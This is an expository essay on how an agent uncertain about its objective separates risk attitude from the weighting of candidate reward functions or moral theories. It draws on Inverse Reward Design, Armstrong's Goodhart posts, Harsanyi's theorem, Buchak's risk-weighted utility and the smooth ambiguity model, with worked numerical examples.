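# Separating risk attitude from value aggregation in agents uncertain about their objective

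## What two decisions does an agent face when it is unsure of its objective?

Most theories of rational choice start from an agent that knows what it wants and is unsure only what its actions will lead to. An agent under objective uncertainty also has several candidate objectives and thinks one of them is correct, but does not know which. The candidates may be moral theories, as for a person who finds both utilitarianism and one of its rivals plausible. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize numerical reward, they are reward functions, which assign a number to each state or action.

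An agent that is unsure of its objective must decide two things before it can act. The first is how cautious to be, or how much to give up to avoid an option that would be worthless if a particular candidate objective turned out to be correct. The second is how much weight to give each candidate, which is hard because the candidates are not measured in the same units. Caution is usually set with a curve and weight by rescaling, but it is not obvious that an agent can adjust one without affecting the other.

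*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a toy version of the problem. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function that sends a robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. It has no entry for lava, because her test maps had none. A reward function that punishes lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should treat both functions as possible. It then needs a way to plan with a probability distribution over reward functions. Planning for their average ignores the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with a single reward function, their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst candidate in a sample, and it mostly avoided the lava. They concede that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

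### Expected value on a scale with no fixed unit

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe a drug that relieves a skin complaint without curing it. There are two other drugs, one a perfect cure and the other fatal, and the doctor cannot tell them apart. If death has a value of −100, a cure +100 and relief +90, then each of these two drugs has an expected value of 0 and the first drug has 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others is certain to be better.

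The standard way to derive such numbers, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is from choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, it is 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, because the zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature.

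For one agent with one known objective this is harmless, since neither convention changes which option has the highest expected value. It becomes a problem when someone wants to add two scales together. Two people may rank the three cities identically and accept the same lotteries, even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three. Their choices do not show this difference. The same problem arises with two candidate objectives inside one agent.

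A concave transform, a curve that flattens as its input rises, makes an agent cautious. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the standard example in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*: most people would take a sure $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Taking the square root of the money produces this preference, because the root of 900,000 is about 949 and half the root of 2 million is about 707. Expected utility theory also allows such a curve in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian who measures the choiceworthiness of an outcome (the strength of the reasons for choosing it) by total welfare may still give an outcome with twice the welfare less than twice the utility.

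### One formula and three options

With these pieces in place, the value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ_i p_i φ( s_i (U_i(a) − z_i) )

U_i(a) is the expected value of option a if candidate i is correct, so it already averages over what might happen. The agent subtracts a zero point z_i, multiplies by a positive scale factor s_i, applies the curve φ, weights the result by the credence p_i, and sums over the candidates. If φ is a straight line, the agent is neutral about which candidate is correct, and the zero points drop out because they shift every option equally. With a curved φ they do not drop out, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that "rewards need a reference point". A normalisation is any rule that fixes the s_i, and sometimes the z_i. The simplest rescales each candidate so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

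Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in the first candidate and 0.4 in the second, and must take one of three options outright. Option A scores 10 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, written (10, 0). B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). The scores are used as they are, with every s_i at 1 and every z_i at 0. Plain expected value gives A 6, B 4 and C 4, so the agent picks A. Applying a square-root curve to each score before averaging gives A 1.90, B 1.26 and C 2, so the agent picks C, which scores 4 whichever candidate is correct.

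Multiplying the second candidate's scores by 100 does not affect which option or gamble scores best under that candidate, but it does change what the agent chooses. The curve does not prevent this, because the square root only reduces the factor of 100 to 10, which is still enough for B to win. Normalising both candidates' scores to the range 0–1 restores the original choices.

| | Straight line | Square-root curve |
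|---|---|---|
| Second candidate multiplied by 100 | **B** (A 6, B 400, C 162.4) | **B** (A 1.90, B 12.65, C 9.20) |
| Both candidates normalised to 0–1 | **A** (A 0.6, B 0.4, C 0.4) | **C** (A 0.6, B 0.4, C 0.63) |

The two controls seem to do different jobs here. Normalisation removes an advantage that B got from the choice of units. The curve makes the agent choose the compromise, C, instead of betting on the likelier candidate. Rescaling alone could not have done this, because the straight-line rule never chooses C under any pair of scale factors. Whatever the weights on the two candidates, either A or B scores at least 5 out of a possible 10, and C scores only 4.

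### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argued that there may be nothing wrong with betting on the likelier candidate objective. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it hard enough. In his example, a robot moves along a row of squares. One candidate reward function gives 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn in the right square. The robot's credences in them are 50.1% and 49.9%, respectively. If it maximises expected value, it goes to the left square and stays there. This looks like a textbook failure, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the second candidate irrelevant.

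But suppose someone who cares only about the right-hand reward has to choose the robot's policy before learning which candidate will get the higher credence, and each is equally likely to. If the robot serves the likelier candidate, this person has an even chance of getting nearly every turn, or about half of the turns on average. If the robot shuttles between the rewards to be fair, it wastes turns crossing the centre square, and if it never pauses, it spends only one turn in four on the right. Longer stays waste fewer turns but never raise the share above half. So this person should endorse the lopsided policy ex ante, before the credences are known, and so should someone who cares only about the left-hand reward. One of them has a complaint only ex post, once their candidate is known to have a credence of 49.9%.

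The argument favours specialising in one candidate over splitting turns between them, but it does not show that the agent should serve the more likely one. Armstrong notes that serving the less likely candidate, or one picked at random, would do equally well by the same test. Specialising does better only because each reward is linear in turns, so that an even chance of getting all the turns is worth as much as a certain half of them. In the three options above, a partisan of either candidate who must choose between an even chance of 10 and a sure 4 should take the chance, which is worth 5. If we take the square root of each score, the chance is worth 1.58 and the sure option is worth 2, so both partisans should want C.

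Armstrong therefore treats the fear of Goodharting as a sign that the problem leaves out something known about human values, and he lists what must be added. The agent should average over candidate objectives instead of choosing the most likely one. The candidates must include the correct objective, and its credence must not be unfairly low. He thinks this condition is the hardest to meet, because a learning process that favours simple rewards will give lower credence to a complicated true one. The last two conditions are normalisation and diminishing returns, which he keeps separate because they fix different problems.

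Normalisation, which puts candidate objectives on a common scale, deals with candidates that are easy to satisfy. Making human lives flourish is hard, while raising a variable labelled "flourishing" may be very easy, and an agent that averages over the candidates will put its effort into whichever one yields large numbers for little work. Normalisation removes this problem entirely, according to Armstrong, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

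The left and right rewards already have a common scale, but the robot still stays in the left square forever. Armstrong addresses this with diminishing returns: after n turns in a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. The reward falls slowly, to about 0.18 after a hundred turns and 0.13 after a thousand. Even so, with any discounting of the future and any credences above zero, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often.

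Commenters on the post were less sure that the two remedies are distinct. One asked how the agent should handle uncertainty about how fast returns diminish, since candidates with slowly diminishing returns would presumably dominate the average. Armstrong proposed renormalising those candidates, which means the second remedy needs the first. Another commenter drew the options as a frontier, with one candidate's score on each axis. Where the frontier bulges outward, the agent chooses a compromise even without diminishing returns. In one of the post's variants, a square worth 0.7 to the left-hand reward and 0.5 to the right-hand one has a plain expected value of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for either extreme. Where the frontier is flat or curves inward, the agent chooses an extreme, and rescaling only changes the credence at which it switches from one extreme to the other. The commenter was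 "still somewhat confused about the exact role of normalization".

Armstrong replied that it has no role there. It exists to stop a 1% credence in 100 times a reward from counting the same as certainty in that reward. He then accepted the commenter's suggestion that, for an agent that averages, a scale factor is a reweighting of beliefs. In the three-option example, multiplying the second candidate by 100 turns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.6 and 40, so the agent behaves as if it were 98.5% sure of the second candidate. This reading seems right, but it is a little uncomfortable because it means that an agent with no curve can look fanatical or fair-minded depending on the choice of units.

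Rohin Shah, a researcher who also commented, added that both the formula and the robot example apply only when the agent cannot learn more about which reward is correct. When it can ask or observe, optimising its current best guess is almost always worse than finding out.

### Where the curve sits

Armstrong's diminishing returns and the formula's φ are both concave, but they apply at different points. His curve is inside each candidate objective, as part of how that objective defines value, and his agent then averages linearly. The formula applies φ across candidates, after an expected value has been computed for each. A curve can also be applied at a third point between these two, to the total return of a single run. In that case, the agent sums the reward from start to finish, applies the curve to the total, and then averages over the ways the run might have gone.

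The three-option example cannot distinguish these positions because every score in it is certain. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether C scores 8 or 0 on both candidates. Its expected value is still 4, so applying a square root across candidates still gives C a score of 2. Applying a square root to total return gives C half the square root of 8, or 1.41, and the agent goes back to A. The first agent is cautious only about which candidate is correct, while the second is also cautious about chance outcomes.

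Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use a work schedule involving toxic substances to show how much it matters where the curve is applied. They compare applying it to each step's reward, to each run's total and to the long-run average. The three agree when the curve is a straight line but can recommend different policies when it is not. Their harm curves are S-shaped, with midpoints at a dose of 25 for one day and 400 for a 30-day month. If the most skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, their average dose is 17.5 a day, which is below the daily midpoint, but their monthly total is 525, which is above the monthly one. Sharing the task with the next most skilled worker spreads out the monthly load, but that worker's dose on a day doing it is 28. A curve applied to each day's dose therefore favours leaving the task with the most skilled worker,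 while a curve applied to the month's total tends to favour sharing it.

A designer cannot, in general, avoid the issue by writing the curve on the total into the step-by-step reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if two ordinary reward functions rank every possible history in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. This means no rewritten reward will add up to the square root of the old total. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, but an ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation by adding the running total to the state the agent observes and making the reward at each step the increase in the curved total.

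Kim and colleagues write the general case as an inner function applied to each run's total and an outer function applied to the resulting averages. Their rewards are all genuine goals to balance, whereas an agent unsure of its objective has one correct candidate and a set of credences, but the formula's φ is also an outer function. Three actions with totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the figures in their small worked example, if the score is the logarithm of the product of the two totals. When the score is applied to each run, the even action wins, with a product of 16 against 9. When it is applied to the averages, the best policy is to toss a coin between the two lopsided actions, because the averages are then (5, 5) and the product is 25. Tossing a coin between options A and B above also gives expected scores of (5, 5), which beats C on both candidates, so C is the square-root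 choice only for an agent that must pick an option outright.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong returned to the question of where caution about objectives belongs. He argued for building everything, including caution, into the candidate objectives and then averaging them linearly. He contrasted this with the most cautious rule, which judges an action by its minimum value across the candidates. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables, exactly one of which must not go negative, and the agent doesn't know which. The minimum rule forbids letting any of them go negative, whatever the gain elsewhere. If one is already negative, the rule requires sacrificing unlimited amounts of ordinary value for a minute chance of repairing it. Armstrong argued that anyone with a good reason for caution can state it as a quantified trade-off and include it in the candidates.

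He says the argument is not fully proven, and it assumes that reasons for caution always take the form of known trade-offs. A commenter on the post described a case where they do not. A driver has to cross a minefield laid by an opponent who wants the vehicle to hit a live mine. The driver has no independent credences about where the mines are, and the sensible way to form some is to work out the worst possible layout, because the opponent will have chosen it.

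## Does a concave utility curve express caution or a measure of value?

Armstrong's proposal to build caution into the candidate objectives faces the older problem that a concave utility curve can describe how an agent treats gambles or how much outcomes are worth. Suppose an outcome has value v and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u = f(v), where u is the number that predicts choices among gambles. We can infer u from those choices, but not how much of its shape comes from v and how much from f.

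*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a favourite book and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is risk averse. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing, so the bet risks a real loss for almost no gain.

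Suppose that having no copy is worth 0 to the gambler, one copy 1, and three copies 1.1. The bet is worth 0.55 on average, so a risk-neutral gambler will refuse it. To a bookseller, three copies are worth three times as much as one, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average. But the bookseller dislikes risk so much that f turns the values 0, 1 and 3 into utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1, and the bookseller also refuses. The two will agree about every other bet on these outcomes because their utilities are identical.

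The square-root curve in the three-option example also has both readings. Someone who cares only about the first candidate, and applies the curve to its scores, finds an even chance of 10 or 0 as good as a sure 2.5. This person may be risk-averse, with the score itself measuring value, or risk-neutral, with value equal to the square root of the score.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that whether the curve expresses caution or value matters to anyone who wants to explain a choice or give advice, since advice has to rest on utilities that exist before the choice does. They are answering the common reply that utility only summarises choices, so the difference doesn't matter. But they concede that Hansson's complaint is "literally meaningless" unless someone can measure utility without presupposing how people treat risk.

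### Bernoulli's hypothesis

In *Lessons from economics*, John Broome restates an argument from his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) about what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. This is the assumption that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u is a linear function of how good things are for them, v, so that u = av + b, with a positive. One unit of benefit for sure is then exactly as good as an even chance of two units or none. For example, if a day's goodness is measured by the hours spent on deep problems in philosophy, one hour for sure is no better than a coin toss between two hours and none. Broome doesn't find this attractive on its face.

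In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli showed that expected utility theory allows caution about money. Extending this to caution about wellbeing itself is easy, but Bernoulli didn't do it, and Broome thinks nobody else did for two centuries.

If the hypothesis is true, a person cannot be cautious about value itself. They can still be cautious about money or books, but only because each extra dollar or book adds less value. The bookseller's case becomes impossible, since refusing the bet would just mean that three copies are not worth three times as much as one.

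Broome's case for the hypothesis starts from what it means for one quantity of good to be larger than another. Suppose a sure 4 is better for someone than an even chance of 10 or 0. Compared with the sure 4, the gamble offers equal chances of gaining the step from 4 to 10 and losing the step from 0 to 4. The gamble is worse, so the loss counts for more than the gain. If "more good" simply means "counts for more", the step from 0 to 4 contains more good than the step from 4 to 10. On a square-root scale, for example, the two steps are 2 and about 1.16.

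Broome says this argument is weak on its own, because it ignores the possibility that the upper step is the larger one and that risk is bad in itself. He thinks it becomes much stronger if the same utilities also determine how one person's good weighs against another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to supply this. It has three premises:

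- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- A gamble that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone is better overall, and two gambles that are equally good for each person are equally good overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that the overall value of a gamble p is a sum of individual utilities,

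V(p) = Σ_i u_i(p)

where u_i is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for person i, in a suitably chosen unit. The reasoning is short in outline. By the Pareto principle, V depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. A coin toss between two gambles averages each person's utility, and because the overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, it averages V as well. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear, so V is a weighted sum, and the choice of units absorbs the weights.

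Suppose the three options are outcomes for two people, with utilities (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. Someone who cares about equality might rank them by the sum of the square roots of the utilities, which is 4 for C and about 3.16 for A and B. But a coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 from C, so the Pareto principle implies that the toss is better overall. Expected utility theory implies that the toss is worse, because a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them, and this ranking puts both below C. This person therefore has to give up the square-root curve, the Pareto principle or expected utility theory.

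In 1967, Peter Diamond rejected the premise that the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. He argued that giving people a chance of a good can be valuable even if they don't receive it, so a coin toss between A and B could be better than either outright.

Now let the same numbers measure wellbeing, and let each person's utility be the square root of their wellbeing. Both people then prefer C to the toss, with an expected utility of 2 against 1.58, and the sum of square roots also ranks C higher. Applying a curve across people is consistent with the theorem when they apply the same curve to their own gambles. As Broome puts it, "the badness of inequality exactly matches the badness of risk".

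Harsanyi thought he had proved utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of wellbeing. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) credit him with the first compelling argument for adding up wellbeing, which Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted. But his theorem only adds up utilities, and treating those as wellbeing requires Bernoulli's hypothesis. Harsanyi defended that step by saying that such utilities express the "subjective importance" people attach to their goals, but Broome thinks the word "utility" misled him.

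### Sen and Weymark's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities help predict choices under uncertainty, but nobody has to use them when talking about welfare. He argued that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

John Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), added that even the straight line is a convention. If we square everyone's utility and call the result utility, a sum of square roots represents the same overall ranking. Kenneth Arrow had made this point about a single person in 1951, noting that someone who maximizes expected utility also maximizes the expected square root of squared utility.

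Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer the objection by supplying the independent concept Sen asked for. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total wellbeing, measured on a scale that doesn't depend on gambles. They then assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the utilitarian also ranks sure outcomes by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

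The two rankings can agree only if each utility is a straight-line function of wellbeing. For example, wellbeing levels of (9, 1) and (5, 5) both add up to 10, so the utilitarian is indifferent between them. If each utility were the square root of wellbeing, the utilities would add up to 4 and about 4.47, so (5, 5) would rank higher. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, given continuity and enough variety in the possible outcomes, only straight-line utilities avoid such conflicts.

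The result depends mostly on the assumption about extending the ranking. If both people are cautious about their own wellbeing, they prefer C to a toss between A and B, even though total wellbeing favours the toss by 10 to 8. A utilitarian who thinks such caution is reasonable will deny that the ranking of gambles must follow everyone's preferences. The result therefore shows that anyone who combines such caution with plain summing has to drop one of Harsanyi's premises, but it doesn't rule out caution about wellbeing.

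Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. She tentatively argues that "wellbeing" was equally unsettled before decision theory. People could agree about which lives were better, and even that $100 helps a poor person more than a rich one, without having fixed a scale. On this view, Harsanyi was free to stipulate a scale, and Sen's demand for proof that it was the right one had no definite content.

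Greaves may well be right about what earlier utilitarians meant, but Hansson's gambler does seem to have said something definite about the spare copies. The gambler can know that they are nearly worthless without an exact scale, and Stefánsson and Bradley argue that such a rough judgement is enough to distinguish the two attitudes. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he still found their proposal inadequate.

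### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the value of a distribution is Σ_i g(w_i), where w_i is person i's wellbeing and g is a concave function. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of people's wellbeing will rank every distribution the same way as a utilitarian who thinks those square roots are the correct measure of wellbeing. Their rankings therefore can't show whether the curve expresses priority for the worse off or is part of how wellbeing is measured.

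Broome concludes that, if utilitarians and prioritarians both accept Harsanyi's premises, they disagree only about how to measure wellbeing. Prioritarians cannot measure it by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because the theorem would then rule out the extra weight that g gives to the worse off. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes two prioritarian theories. One gives extra weight to the worse off on a primitive scale of wellbeing, and the other does so on the scale of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. She argues that the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support the utility version at all.

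Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve reject the link between risk and inequality. They argue that when one person risks a loss for the chance of a gain, nobody else can complain, but when one person loses so that another can gain, fairness is at stake. If they are right, caution and concern for the worse off need separate curves. Broome replies that this intuition contradicts Harsanyi's conclusion, so they must say which of his premises is false, and they don't. David McCarthy and Wlodek Rabinowicz do. McCarthy gives up expected utility for the overall ranking, and Rabinowicz gives up the Pareto principle.

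### Caution outside the utility curve

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) moves caution from the curve on outcomes to a separate function on probabilities. Order an option's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u_1 to u_n, and let P_j be the probability of getting outcome j or something better. In the form that Stefánsson and Bradley give, the option's risk-weighted expected utility is

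REU = u_1 + Σ_{j=2..n} r(P_j) (u_j − u_{j−1})

The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each improvement over it, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, the agent is cautious. Stefánsson and Bradley describe Ann and Bob, who value money in the same way and agree on the odds. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, while Bob will pay up to $3. If utility is proportional to dollars, r(0.5) is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob.

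This adds another way to explain the choice of C. With r(p) = p² and no curve on the scores, a bet that gives 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth 10p². The square-root curve gives the same value, so bets of this form can't distinguish the two explanations, but an even chance of 10 or 4 can. Buchak's formula makes that bet worth 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5, while the square-root curve makes it worth about 6.66. An agent with the risk function would therefore prefer a sure 6 to the bet, but an agent with the square-root curve would not.

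Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utility curve can produce. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the riskier option gives up a 1% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $4 million more, so anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the sure million must also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. A risk function allows both preferences. Let the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The sure million then has a value of 1 and the lottery 0.990, while the 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

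The economist Matthew Rabin's calibration result (2000) is further evidence that the curve alone cannot explain all risk aversion. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 at any level of wealth below $300,000. Under expected utility theory, the same person with $290,000 must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. This holds whether we read the curve as caution or as diminishing marginal value, because the calculation uses only u.

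Harsanyi's link between a person's gambles and overall good can hold without expected utility. *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) proves similar theorems without assuming it, in which a single ranking of gambles for individuals completely determines the social ranking.

One of Stefánsson and Bradley's two objections to Buchak is that her formula cannot explain why people prefer a bet on a coin they know is fair to the same bet on a coin that is either double-headed or double-tailed, when they think heads is equally likely on both. The probabilities and prizes are the same, so the formula gives the bets the same value. Some readers will think the preference is irrational and count this in her favour.

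Stefánsson and Bradley also object to Buchak's account of what r is. Buchak says it is neither a belief nor a desire, but "measures how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". They find this hard to understand. Bob would rather have $5 than a bet worth $5 on average, and he will refuse bets and hedge so that he holds a sure amount instead of a gamble. This suggests that his attitude to risk is a desire by Buchak's own criterion, since he tries to make the world fit it.

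They therefore treat caution as a desire about chances. In their theory, an agent assigns a desirability to "having a half chance of $100" just as it does to having $50. If the agent values money at face value but values the half chance at less than $50, it is cautious about the chance, not the money. An agent can also be neutral about chances of money but very cautious about chances of illness.

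The theory also covers the two coins. A bet on the fair coin gives a half chance of $100 for certain, while a bet on the other coin gives either certainty of $100 or no chance at all. If an agent assigns a desirability of 1 to $100, 0.6 to a half chance of it and 0.7 to $50, it prefers $50 to the half chance, which is ordinary risk aversion. It also prefers the fair coin, at 0.6, to the other coin, at 0.5. If money were worth its face value, $50 would be at 0.5, and a half chance could not be both worse than $50 and better than the other coin. So on this theory, an agent with both preferences must also value additional money less as the amount grows.

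### Measuring value without gambles

The prioritarian and the bookseller both need a scale of value that doesn't come from gambles. Greaves knows of three attempts to specify one for wellbeing. The first two assume that wellbeing is happiness. One counts the distinguishable steps between levels of happiness, and the other uses whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. She sees no particular reason to think either number would track how much a change matters. The third uses trade-offs between different parts of a life, and it works only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others.

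*A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) develops the trade-off method. Suppose someone is indifferent between 4 units of a good on each of two days and 16 units on one day with none on the other. This fits a value equal to the square root of the daily amount, since 2 + 2 = 4 + 0. Someone who is indifferent between 4 units on each day and 8 on one day with none on the other seems to value the good in proportion to its amount. If both people apply a square-root curve to gambles on a single day's amount, the curve's concavity comes entirely from diminishing value for the first person and entirely from caution for the second.

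They will also differ over hedging. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two days brings 4 units, and another decides whether both days bring 4 units or neither does. The cautious person prefers the first, hedged toss, which has an expected utility of 2 against 1.41, while the other person is indifferent. Aumann admits that independence between days is a strong assumption, since having Chinese food today may affect what one wants tomorrow, but he thinks it is a good enough approximation. An experiment to measure the two attitudes separately needs some assumption of this kind.

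Buchak needs utility to be something in the agent's mind that choices only help to discover. Wedgwood quotes her description of it as a "real mental state". Her formula can recover utility from choices among gambles if the same risk function applies to all of them, but the gambler who is careful only about health is a reason to doubt that the same function does apply to all of them.

Stefánsson and Bradley take their scale from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of an uncertain prospect is the average desirability of its possibilities, weighted by the agent's credences. Because this averaging is linear, caution about known chances is possible. This is awkward for uncertainty about the objective, because a credence that some moral theory is correct is not a known chance. An agent that followed their theory would average linearly over its candidate objectives, and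 any curve φ would have to describe how desirable it finds each score.

Broome thinks ethical judgements help to fix the metric of good, but the philosopher Jake Nebel disagrees and would prefer an independent way of comparing people. Someone who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis needs no scale beyond gambles, but φ can then no longer express caution about value itself. It can still express a difference between the agent and a candidate objective. If U_i comes from the gambles that would be right if candidate i were correct, a concave φ makes the agent more cautious than it should be if candidate i is correct. Whether that is ever justified also depends on Bernoulli's hypothesis, through a version of Harsanyi's theorem that replaces people with candidate objectives.

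## How does the economics of ambiguity separate attitudes from beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves little room for a curve across people, but economists use one to model a single person who doesn't know the odds. They call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and use risk for cases where the person knows the odds. Their best-known model with such a curve has the same form as the formula for V(a), and the paper that introduced it says that it separates what an agent believes from how cautious the agent is.

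### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg introduced the standard example in 1961. In a scaled-down version, an urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is either blue or green. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random and wins $100 if correct. Many people bet on red rather than blue, and many of the same people bet on "blue or green" rather than "red or green".

No single assignment of probabilities justifies both choices. The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue. Green wins under both bets in the second pair, so the second choice makes sense only if blue is more likely than red. Together, the choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an amount that two bets both pay in some event should not affect the choice between them.

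The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "blue or green" is 2/3, whatever the urn contains, but the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also found considerable room for ambiguity aversion in people's portfolio choices, without assuming any particular formula.

### The smooth model

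Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed what economists now call the smooth model, and *Econometrica* published the paper in 2005. The agent has several probability models m in mind, such as the possible contents of the urn, and values a bet f at

V(f) = Σ_m μ(m) φ( E_m[u(f)] )

The agent first calculates the expected utility of the bet under each model, using an ordinary utility function u. It then applies the curve φ to each result and averages the transformed values, weighting them by its credences μ in the models. The function u encodes the agent's attitude to risk, μ its beliefs about the odds, and φ its attitude to ambiguity.

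Suppose the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to contain zero, one or two blue balls. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, so expected utility is the chance of winning.

| Bet | Chance of winning with 0, 1 and 2 blue balls | V with a straight line | V with a square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Blue | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| Red or green | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.798 |
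| Blue or green | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.816 |

The square-root agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. It values the bet on blue the same as a known 21.6% chance of winning, because 0.465 squared is 0.216. The straight-line agent is indifferent in both cases, as if it had merged the three models into their average.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ from two utility functions for money. The function u applies to lotteries with known odds, and v applies to bets on which probability model is true. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility in both settings. They also assume that it treats an ordinary bet f as if, under each model m, it paid its certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E_m[u(f)]), which is the sure sum exactly as good as the bet would be if that model were true. The agent then applies v to each of these sums and averages the results across models, so φ is v applied to u⁻¹.

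So φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u. If u and v are both square roots, φ is a straight line, and the agent is cautious about money but no more cautious when it doesn't know the odds. Ambiguity aversion in this model is extra caution about a guess that the agent considers less well informed than a lottery's stated odds.

Klibanoff and colleagues suggest that the inner expectation could be replaced, for example by a rule that bends probabilities in the manner of Buchak's risk function. But the agent's measure of risk may then depend on whether it averages the risk across its models or merges the models first. Suppose an agent measures risk by the average of the worst half of its possible losses, and two equally credible models imply sure losses of 10 and 0. Averaging the risk across the models gives 5. If the agent merges the models first, it faces an even chance of losing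 10 or nothing, and the average of the worst half is 10. Expected loss is 5 either way. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proves that expected loss is the only measure for which the two procedures can always agree, even if the agent may merge its models in some other way. With any other measure, a straight φ no longer guarantees that the agent acts as it would with one model and the same attitude to risk.

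### Maxmin as a limit

In an older model, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989), the agent has a set of probability models and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. This model has no φ or μ, but it also produces Ellsberg's choices, since the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on blue.

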